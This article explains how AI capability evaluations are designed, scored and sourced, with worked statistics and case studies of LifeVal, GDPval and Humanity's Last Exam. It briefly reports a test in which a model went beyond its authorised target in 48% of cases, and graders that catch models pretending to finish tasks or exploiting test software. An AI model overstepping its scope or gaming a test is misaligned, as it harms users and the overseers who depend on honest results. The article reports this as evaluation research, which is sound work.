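# How capability evaluations are built: choosing target tasks and sourcing test items for AI models

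## What a capability evaluation is made of

A capability evaluation is a set of test items and a method of scoring them, used to estimate how well an AI model does some kind of task. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text or, increasingly, act through other software. One evaluation might consist of 200 arithmetic problems, another of a few dozen software projects with a bug in each. A benchmark is an evaluation that other researchers can also run. The result is usually a single percentage, and most of the difficulty is in working out what it measures.

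### One item, from prompt to score

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems from 2021, is made up of arithmetic problems like this one: A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls; how many are left? The *item* includes this question, any files or software that go with the prompt (here there are none), and the standard for scoring the answer, here a *reference solution* of 25.

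The *harness* is the software that presents the item to the model and records the reply. It adds instructions to the question, perhaps to reason first and then write the final number alone on the last line. It also sets conditions such as whether the model has a calculator and how long it may work. The model trained for the GSM8K paper had a calculator. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, favours handling the arithmetic inside the benchmark, because otherwise two laboratories can get different scores just because their set-ups differ.

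The *grader* then scores the answer. It can be an expert, a program or another model. For the baker item, a few lines of code can compare the last line of the model's answer with 25 and return 1 or 0. Finally, a rule combines the scores of all the items. The simplest rule is the average, so a model that gets 140 items right out of 200 scores 70%.

### Scoring and combining

The baker's item uses *exact match*, which requires the answer to equal the reference solution. This method takes few resources and gives the same result every time, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it for at least part of their scoring. It fails when a right answer can take several forms. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the computed results of published research. One cause was a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because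 the reference answer was 96.124991…, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. After repairs to the grading and the items, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much each change contributed to the increase.

*Test-based* scoring runs something and checks the result. For a program, that means a suite of automated tests. For an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) asked to book a flight, the grader checks the airline's database for the reservation and ignores the agent's closing message. The advantage is that any route to the right result passes. The weakness is that a test can check for something that wasn't in the prompt. Anthropic gives the example of an item that asks for a script without naming a file location, while the tests check only one location.

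Many kinds of work, such as legal memos and market studies, have no single right answer and can't be tested by running them. A *rubric* breaks the judgement into criteria that are scored separately. Experts can apply it, or another model can do so far more cheaply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks evaluators to check model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that the wish to automate grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily.

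In *pairwise* scoring, the grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This helps where people can recognise quality more easily than they can define it. But the result is a win rate against a particular opponent, so a model can win 80% of its comparisons because the opponent is poor. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes two known biases: the order of the answers can sway the grader, and a model used as grader tends to prefer its own output, so it should ideally come from a different model family from the models it grades.

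An item with several checks needs a rule for combining their results. The evaluator can require every check to pass, or can weight the checks and give partial credit. Repeated attempts also need a rule, since a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model succeeds 75% of the time on every item and gets three attempts at each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and the chance of three successes is 0.75³, about 42%. An evaluator could honestly report either figure as the model's score. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one good answer is enough and the second for agents that deal with customers.

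Test items for earlier language models usually consisted of one prompt and one reply, often in the style of a school or university exam. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, from conference papers of 2018 to 2024, used complete real-world tasks. As models turned into agents, evaluators began to give them whole pieces of work, such as fixing a bug in a real software project (SWE-bench), building the core of the Linux operating system from source code (Terminal-Bench), or producing the documents that professionals deliver to clients (OpenAI's GDPval). These tasks seldom have a one-line answer, so grading them relies much more on tests, rubrics and pairwise comparison than grading GSM8K did.

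### Capability, tendency and usefulness

A capability is what a model can do, while a tendency, or propensity, is what it usually does. If the baker's problem left out the number of rolls sold, it would test whether the model invents a figure or points out the gap, rather than whether it can do arithmetic. A model can be excellent at arithmetic and still have a habit of inventing figures.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into formulas. For capabilities they start from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and psychological tests:

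P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability. A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely inside a band and unlikely on either side of it. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

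In their experiments, estimates of a tendency from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside that benchmark, and capability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone. The work covered only four tendencies, including a preference for red over blue, and the experimenters deliberately pushed the models towards each extreme. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers a wider set of rubrics and items.

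Usefulness in a product is a third matter, because it depends on people. A model that solves every baker's problem may still not help a baker who has to type in the stock by hand. Measuring usefulness therefore takes a different kind of study. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the AI system with people who have only, for example, an internet search. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to different groups of real users and compares the results. Carro and colleagues exclude such studies from their definition of capability evaluation. Anthropic uses both automated items and A/B tests. Automated items can run on every change to a product without affecting users, while an A/B test takes days or weeks but measures what users actually got done.

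### Who uses the scores

Developers are the most frequent users of capability evaluations. They run the same items on two versions of a system and keep the better one. Anthropic's engineers also use evaluations to decide whether to adopt a new model, and say that teams without evaluations face weeks of testing for each new model.

Buyers also use evaluation reports. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the reports' users. NIST's AI centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement.

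Evaluations also inform decisions about release and safety. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four named risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and to repeat the process until the risk is acceptable. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

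These users need different things from a score. A developer mostly wants to know which of two scores is higher. A buyer wants to predict how well the model will do the buyer's own work. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do at its best. For that purpose, a low score caused by a clumsy prompt is worse than no score, because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

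### Validity, coverage and reliability

Four terms describe how an evaluation can succeed or fail. All of them refer to the *target task*, the real activity that the evaluation is meant to provide evidence about.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the capability that an evaluation's makers say it measures. Several items from the research organisation METR lacked it because METR told agents to reach a stated score but set the grader to require a higher one. Models that followed the instruction therefore scored worse than models that ignored it.

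*Predictive validity* is how well scores forecast what the model does in actual use. Qodo, which makes code-review software, used short coding items that lacked it. They showed little gain from Claude Opus 4.5, even though the model was better at longer, more complex work.

*Coverage* is the share of the target task's variety that the items represent. AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, has poor coverage as a test of arithmetic because its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, and models struggle with larger ones.

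*Reliability* is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement and nothing relevant has changed. It fails when two runs of one model differ by more than the published gap between two models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing evaluation results, states that this can happen.

(Reliability has a second meaning in this field. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) concerns the reliability of agents themselves. An agent that fails every other time is unreliable, and a good evaluation will measure that quite reliably.)

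Of the four, construct validity is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a partial remedy from the social sciences. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and their scores should correlate less with scores on benchmarks that measure something else. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity.

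### How precise is a score of 70%?

Part of the reliability question has an exact answer. A set of items is a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For items that score 1 or 0, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of items passed and n the number of items. For 70% on 200 items this is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 0.032. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval: about 6 points either way, so roughly 64% to 76%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

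Miller illustrates this with two fictional models. One model's 2.5-point lead on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 items is statistically significant, while the other's 3.1-point lead on a programming benchmark of 164 items is indistinguishable from noise. He compares the models item by item, which removes some of the noise because they tend to do badly on the same items. Even so, he calculates that an evaluation needs nearly 1,000 items to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, under assumptions he considers reasonable. Anthropic tells product teams to start with 20 to 50 items, which can be enough early in a product's life, when a single change may move the score by 30 points.

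The formula assumes that the evaluator drew the items independently from a much larger population of similar items. Related items violate this assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula is valid for the wider population but gives too wide an interval for the fixed set, where the only uncertainty is how much the model varies from run to run.

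Formulas of this kind can't detect a bad grader. If exact match rejects correct answers, a test with 10,000 items will produce a very precise but wrong score.

### Where the items come from

Hardly anyone draws items at random from a well-defined population. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of the benchmarks, while 39.3% relied at least partly on whatever data lay within easy reach. In practice, the makers of evaluations have four main sources:

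- Experts write items out of their own working knowledge.
- Public records of work, such as bug reports and the repairs that followed, supply tasks that somebody has already done, though the solutions may also sit in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination.
- Models and programs generate items cheaply and in almost any number.
- Usage logs, the stored records of what real users asked a deployed system and what it did, show what people want from it.

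Most evaluations take their test items from more than one source. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only about a third of benchmarks relied on a single source. New handcrafted items appeared in 43.3% of benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks, and 31.2% included items that a language model had generated.

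## Choosing a capability and writing the test plan

Evaluators need to decide what the items should test before collecting them. A firm that wants to know whether a model is "good at bookkeeping" must first decide which part of bookkeeping it means, which cases come up and how much each should count. A *test plan* records those decisions in a table that lists the kinds of item in the set, with the number of each and its weight in the final score.

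### How developers pick a target

One way to choose target tasks is by their economic value. GDPval used gross domestic product as the starting point for selecting tasks from 44 occupations, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). This approach misses work that nobody pays for, such as filling in a family's benefit forms.

Developers can instead start from what users want. They can survey people, as OpenAI did for LifeVal, its set of everyday tasks, or study how people already use a system, as ShellBench does with records of interactions. A survey can reveal needs that no product meets yet, but respondents have to imagine the assistant they are being asked about. Records show real requests, but only from people who already use the system, and only for things they think it can do.

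Developers build some evaluations in response to failures. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This test measures a tendency rather than a capability, but the choice of target works the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on invented facts in cases that users had flagged. However, a failure can become a test item only if someone notices it, and users flag absurd answers much more readily than slightly wrong figures in a long document.

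Safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for them in advance, and an evaluation has to show which side of a threshold a model is on. 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. In item response theory, an item is most informative about a model that has about a 50% chance of solving it, so the test set needs many items that a model at the threshold would solve about half the time. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. A perfect score shows that a model can solve every item in the set, but not how much more it could do.

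Evaluators can also choose a target because existing tests don't cover it. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) justifies a new biology benchmark by arguing that many older ones cover narrow domains or isolated skills, while working researchers have to reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do next.

### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often benchmark makers skip the planning. They started with 46,114 conference papers, cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search and to 522 with a language model, and gave the rest to 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each one, covering what it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere. Bean and colleagues turned the findings into eight recommendations:

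| Recommendation | What it asks of the makers | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what is in scope and what isn't; measure its parts separately | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether format or instructions cause failures | 21.1% required a special output format |
| Make the items representative | Use random or stratified sampling; vary the wording | 12.3% used only data within easy reach, and another 27.0% did so in part |
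| Admit the limits of reused data | Compare results on the new and the original set | 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it and keep a held-out set | No figure |
| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | Check that failures come from the target skill | No figure |
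| Justify construct validity | Explain the choice of tasks and scoring, and their link to real uses | 53.4% gave evidence of validity |

These percentages are fairly rough. Two reviewers read the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers from six academic conferences, so it leaves out most of what AI companies publish themselves. It also counts design faults without estimating how much each one changes a score, and a benchmark with a contested definition may still rank models sensibly.

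GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, does well on most of the checklist, and Bean and colleagues call it generally valid. Its makers attribute its difficulty to two skills, reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the score doesn't separate them. If a model answers the baker's problem with 96, it has multiplied the trays by the rolls and left out the sale, but the answer doesn't show whether it misread the question or reasoned badly. Bean and colleagues suggest marking how much of each skill each problem demands, so that an evaluator could see whether failures increase with the demand for reading or for reasoning.

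### From "bookkeeping" to a table

A hypothetical firm wants a model to help with its books. "Bookkeeping" is too vague to test, so the firm chooses a narrower task. Given one receipt and the ledger, the model must name the entry that records the payment or report that there is none. Tax treatment and fraud are out of scope. Bean and colleagues also recommend stating what doesn't count when a term has no agreed definition. The firm might specify that picking the entry with the nearest amount doesn't count as matching the receipt.

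The firm next divides the task into parts. The model has to read the receipt, find candidate entries, choose between them and recognise when none fits. If the receipts are bad photographs, a low score may mean only that the model can't read them. The firm can check this by running the same items with typed copies of the receipts.

Then the firm needs a *sampling frame*, the list from which it will draw cases. Last year's receipts are an obvious choice, and better than last month's, because one month may be full of Christmas parties or annual subscriptions. But this list leaves out ledger entries that have no receipt, so if the firm cares about those, it needs a second list, taken from the ledger.

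Finally, a clerk sorts a random sample of the receipts and finds four kinds. The table gives each kind's share of use and the pass rate of a model that the firm later tests:

| Kind of case | Share of use | Pass rate | Share × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One receipt, one entry, same amount | 60% | 90% | 54.0 |
| Amounts differ because of a tip or exchange rate | 25% | 70% | 17.5 |
| One payment covers several receipts | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
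| No matching entry | 5% | 60% | 3.0 |

The last column adds up to 79.5%, which estimates how often the model will be right on the mix of receipts the firm receives. The plain mean of the four pass rates is 67.5%. That figure would be correct for a firm where a missing entry is as common as an ordinary match, but such firms are probably rare.

The choice of weights can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a second model scores 80%, 70%, 70% and 80% on the four kinds. Its weighted score is 76.5%, three points below the first model's, but its plain mean is 75%, 7.5 points above the first model's.

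Usage shares aren't always the right weights, since they treat every mistake as equally bad. A receipt with no entry may mean that spending went unrecorded. If the firm considers mistakes on these receipts ten times as serious as any others, it can give them a weight of 50 instead of 5 and divide by the new total weight of 145. The first model then scores 73.4% and the second 77.6%. The firm has to choose the weights itself, ideally before it sees any scores, because no statistical formula can settle them.

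### Why rare cases need extra items

Suppose the firm can afford 200 items. If it draws them at random, it will get about 120 ordinary receipts and only 10 with no matching entry. With 10 items, the 95% interval around a pass rate of 60% runs from about 30% to 90%, so the firm couldn't tell whether the model handles these receipts poorly or very well.

The usual remedy is *stratified sampling*. The firm divides the frame into its four kinds, draws a chosen number at random from each, and uses the weights to restore the true proportions. The standard error of the weighted score is

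SE = √(Σ w²p(1 − p)/n)

where w is the share of a kind, p its pass rate and n its number of items, and the sum runs over the four kinds. Here are the 95% margins, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing the 200 items (in the order of the table above):

| Items of each kind | Whole score | Several receipts | No matching entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 50, 20, 10 | ±5.3 | ±22 | ±30 |
| 80, 50, 40, 30 | ±5.4 | ±15 | ±18 |
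| 50, 50, 50, 50 | ±6.1 | ±14 | ±14 |

Moving 40 items from the ordinary receipts to the two rarest kinds makes the overall score only slightly less precise and makes the results for those two kinds much more useful. The model passes 90% of ordinary receipts, so the 120th ordinary receipt adds very little information.

The extra items then have to count for less. With 80, 50, 40 and 30 items, each ordinary receipt contributes 0.75% of the final score (60% divided by 80) and each receipt with no entry about 0.17% (5% divided by 30). Averaging all 200 results without the weights gives a score of 72.5%, which is seven points too low.

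An equal split makes sense when the makers want to compare the kinds with each other. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) divides 400 tasks evenly among shopping, DIY, gaming and food, so a plain average gives gaming the same weight as food. Publishing the results for each kind avoids much of this problem, because readers can apply their own weights. A firm that does half its business abroad could weight the receipt pass rates above by its own share of each kind, without retesting.

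### LifeVal: from time diaries to 169 tasks

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI published *LifeVal*, which it describes as a measure of how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks, from finding childcare to dealing with government paperwork. Most of the numbers are in interactive charts, and 박 (2026) extracts them in a PyTorch Korea forum post, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*.

The sampling frame came from two datasets on how people spend their days, the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. OpenAI then asked a representative sample of 3,995 people several questions about how much they wanted a personal assistant's help with each task. The survey matters because time diaries don't record tasks that people gave up on, such as a benefits claim with too many forms. The result was 169 tasks in areas such as care, health, education, household administration,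 personal finance and shopping. One task is applying for food assistance in Texas, and another is searching for a home in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. The published examples are so specific to the United States that 박 sees no basis for expecting the same scores in Korea.

For each task OpenAI averaged the model's results over several attempts, and then averaged the 169 tasks with equal weight. All the scores below use the same setting for how much the model reasons ("xhigh"):

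| Model | Release | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

The rise from GPT-5.2 is far too big to be noise, but the last step could be. For a score of 80% on 169 tasks, the simple formula gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. Partial credit, repeated attempts and a task-by-task comparison would narrow that, but OpenAI has published no error ranges, as 杨 (2026) points out in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*. At the highest reasoning setting the order reverses, with GPT-5.6 scoring 82.6% at an estimated $9.65 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra scoring 82.5% at $20.04.

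OpenAI used LifeVal for a year to track its models and decide what to improve. It also trained them on browser use, computer use and tasks that connect to other services. Much of the rise in scores may well be real progress at running errands, which was the company's aim. But because OpenAI used the scores to choose its improvements, an independent check on those improvements would require a held-out set.

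The announcement leaves out the full task list, the scoring method and the software environment. It also doesn't define the "average reward" behind the percentages, so 박 warns against reading 80.6% as the share of tasks the model completed. 杨 lists example scores of 93.1% for finding a kindergarten, 98.0% for organising flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning a diabetic parent's meals. All three are well above the average in the table, so they are a poor guide to where the models fail.

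OpenAI also released a 16-page paper that supplies some of the missing grading details, according to *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Two graders built on GPT-5.6 score each attempt. One checks whether the model really did the task, such as buying the ticket, or only pretended to. The other looks for attempts to exploit the test's software and gives them zero. Human experts carried out at least three rounds of review, though 新智元 doesn't specify whether they reviewed the tasks or the grades. The article doesn't include the grading criteria, a definition of the reward or a figure for how often the graders agree with people.

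GPT-5.6 is one of the models tested, and the graders are also based on it. Graders usually favour their own output, which could matter when two scores in the table are 0.6 points apart. GPT-5.2 was the only model that failed tasks because it ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so part of its 24-point deficit to GPT-5.4 may come from a length limit rather than worse judgement.

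新智元 also gives different totals: 148 tasks and more than 3,800 people, against 169 and 3,995 in the announcement. The article doesn't explain the difference, so the paper and the charts may describe different versions of the set. It adds that the survey matched the US census and asked what people would pay for help. By that measure, a perfect assistant for these tasks would be worth $1.7 trillion a year to American consumers. Because this figure adds up answers about a product that doesn't exist, it is better evidence of which tasks people care about than of what they would spend. The published score doesn't weight tasks by what people would pay, so a task they would pay a lot to hand over counts the same as any other.

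### Finding the gaps in existing benchmarks

Existing benchmarks may already contain some of the items a test plan calls for, but their titles and descriptions are a poor guide to what they test. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark that might never test for haikus. The paper's tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. The user enters an intended use, and a language model writes three sample items for it. The tool then retrieves the stored items closest in meaning to those samples, and a model discards the obviously irrelevant ones. The search takes about five seconds.

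The tool searches with invented samples because benchmark items rarely include the name of the skill they test. For example, an item that tests whether a model knows what "it" refers to won't contain the words "pronoun resolution". With samples, 89% of the top 20 results for broad topics such as law were at least partly relevant, compared with 76% when the tool searched for the user's own words.

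Changing one word in the query can expose a gap in coverage. When Diddee and colleagues replaced "programming in Python" with "programming in Go", the number of available items dropped sharply. A high score for "programming" on these benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about Python, and a company that writes its software in Go should be wary of it.

The tool can also show that models rank differently on items about the same subject. Some models ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism but near the bottom when they had to complete a passage instead. A test plan should therefore specify the format of the items as well as their subject, and the format should be close to what users will ask for.

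Ten language-technology practitioners checked the search results and found them relevant for a wide range of uses. The tool is weaker on specific applications, such as studying for a particular exam, where a language model judged only 56% of the top 20 results to be at least partly relevant. That is a problem for the firm with the receipts, whose needs are very specific. If it searches for receipts with no ledger entry and gets nothing useful, there may be no benchmark with such items, or the tool may have missed them. Reading the nearest results would help the firm work out which. If they are all ordinary matches, the firm can use them for the 60% row of its plan but will have to find the other three kinds elsewhere.

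## Items written by experts

The firm with the receipts still needs items for three of its four kinds of case, and its own clerks know those cases best. A clerk could write an item in half an hour by finding a payment that covered several receipts, copying the relevant page of the ledger and noting the right entry. But a colleague might fail to solve it because the first clerk knew that the supplier always bills in two instalments and forgot to mention it. So someone else has to check the item before the firm uses it.

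For a large evaluation, the makers recruit and screen experts, brief them, and ask them to draft tasks, each with a reference solution or a rubric. Other experts review each draft, the writer revises it, and the makers accept or reject it. OpenAI has described each of these steps for GDPval, its set of professional tasks.

### Choosing the occupations and the writers

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They usually chose five occupations per sector, taking those with the largest total wages among the ones people do mostly on a computer.

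Patwardhan and colleagues found these occupations using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each task as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. They ended up with 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

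Total wages are the number of workers times their average pay, so the rule favours large occupations and can exclude a small profession even if its members earn a lot. The items also leave out the physical work of the chosen occupations, so an item about nursing can involve writing clinical notes but not taking a blood sample.

The writers needed at least four years in the occupation and had 14 on average. Their CVs had to show recognition, promotion and management duties, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants wrote items for the full set. This screening probably keeps out people who don't know the job, but it also selects people who have moved into management and may now do less of the routine work themselves.

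Each occupation had at least five qualified experts and at least 30 items. If five people split 30 items evenly, each writes six, so one person's habits can shape a fifth of the items about property managers, for example.

### Drafting and review

A GDPval item has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the document, spreadsheet, drawing or recording that an expert produced in response. The experts matched each request to tasks in O*NET so that GDPval's developers could see which parts of an occupation the items covered.

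OpenAI's models screened each draft first. They flagged requests that didn't fit the occupation, didn't need a computer, lacked files or looked like five minutes' work. The writers could overrule them. Then at least three people reviewed the item:

1. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules.
2. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the context provided.
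3. Another expert went back and forth with the writer until the item was good enough.

Items went through five human reviews on average. At first, OpenAI's researchers read every task themselves to find the best writers, then trained those writers as reviewers. This is an efficient way to find reviewers, but people drawn from the same pool and trained the same way may share blind spots.

The full set has 1,320 items, of which OpenAI released 220, five for each occupation. The released items' coverage of O*NET looks much broader when measured by general work activities (26 of 41, or 63%) than by specific tasks (208 of 1,470, or 14%).

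### Grading against a human expert

GDPval uses pairwise scoring. A professional from the relevant occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human expert, and ranks the deliverables. The graders could sometimes guess the source of a deliverable because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

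To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement between human graders averaged 71%. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would average 50%, so professionals differ a lot about which piece of work is better.

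OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. That is five points below the rate at which human graders agreed with each other, or about three quarters of the way from chance (50%) to that rate. The automated grader agreed with people less on the output of strong OpenAI models. It can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public items, because it has no internet access, runs only Python and handles sounds other than speech poorly.

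An automated grader is desirable because human grading takes so long. An expert comparison took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each public item, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Testing one model therefore took about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year.

In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. It did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Black squares had spoiled over half of GPT-5's PDF files. When Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to inspect its files before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. It's reasonable for a score to reflect such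 flaws, because clients care about them, but this means the score doesn't measure professional knowledge alone.

Work that loses these comparisons can still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic (about 3% were catastrophic) and preferred the model's version in 23% of cases.

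The models in that first round are now several generations old. Newer results appear on a public leaderboard, which is republished by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. Claude's 47.6% includes ties, so it isn't directly comparable with a newer win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that pairwise scoring has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. The scores would then still distinguish between models, but they would no longer show how the models compare with a professional.

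### What an item is worth in hours and dollars

The writers estimated how long each task takes in real life, and reviewers corrected the estimates. Each task's dollar value is its estimated time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. Across the full set, the means are 8.6 hours and $391, and the medians are 4 hours and $147. A few long projects, including one of 605 hours, raise the means. These numbers are rough. For the 220 public items, the paper's summary of task characteristics gives a mean of 9.5 hours, while its cost analysis uses 404 minutes, or about 6.7 hours.

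The cost analysis asks how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. Suppose she gives the task to the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for the review, H the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 39%. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes instead of 404.

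| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, ignoring review | Speed-up with review and one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but using it would have slowed the professional down, because she would have spent nearly two hours reviewing work that she then usually had to redo. The formula underestimates the models' usefulness by treating every losing deliverable as worthless, when many of GPT-5's were usable, but it also overestimates it by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that get through.

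### Keeping only the questions that models fail

GDPval's writers tried to describe typical work. Other benchmark makers want the hardest questions they can get, and they can find these by testing each draft question on current models and keeping the ones the models fail. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used this method.

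*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries wrote questions with short or multiple-choice answers, each with a detailed solution. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone who got a question accepted. Before a question could be submitted, it was tested on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. All the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, then to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

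Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and the models "failed" all 2,100 of them, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter. With better models, the share would be higher. If only 7,000 questions had passed, the same 2,100 would have made up 30%. Real models sometimes make the same mistake as the question's author, so the filter would remove a few wrong keys, but it still concentrates errors, and the reviewers who check the remaining questions have to be very good at finding them.

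Many HLE questions were so specialised that the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify the full solution, only to check that the question met the guidelines.

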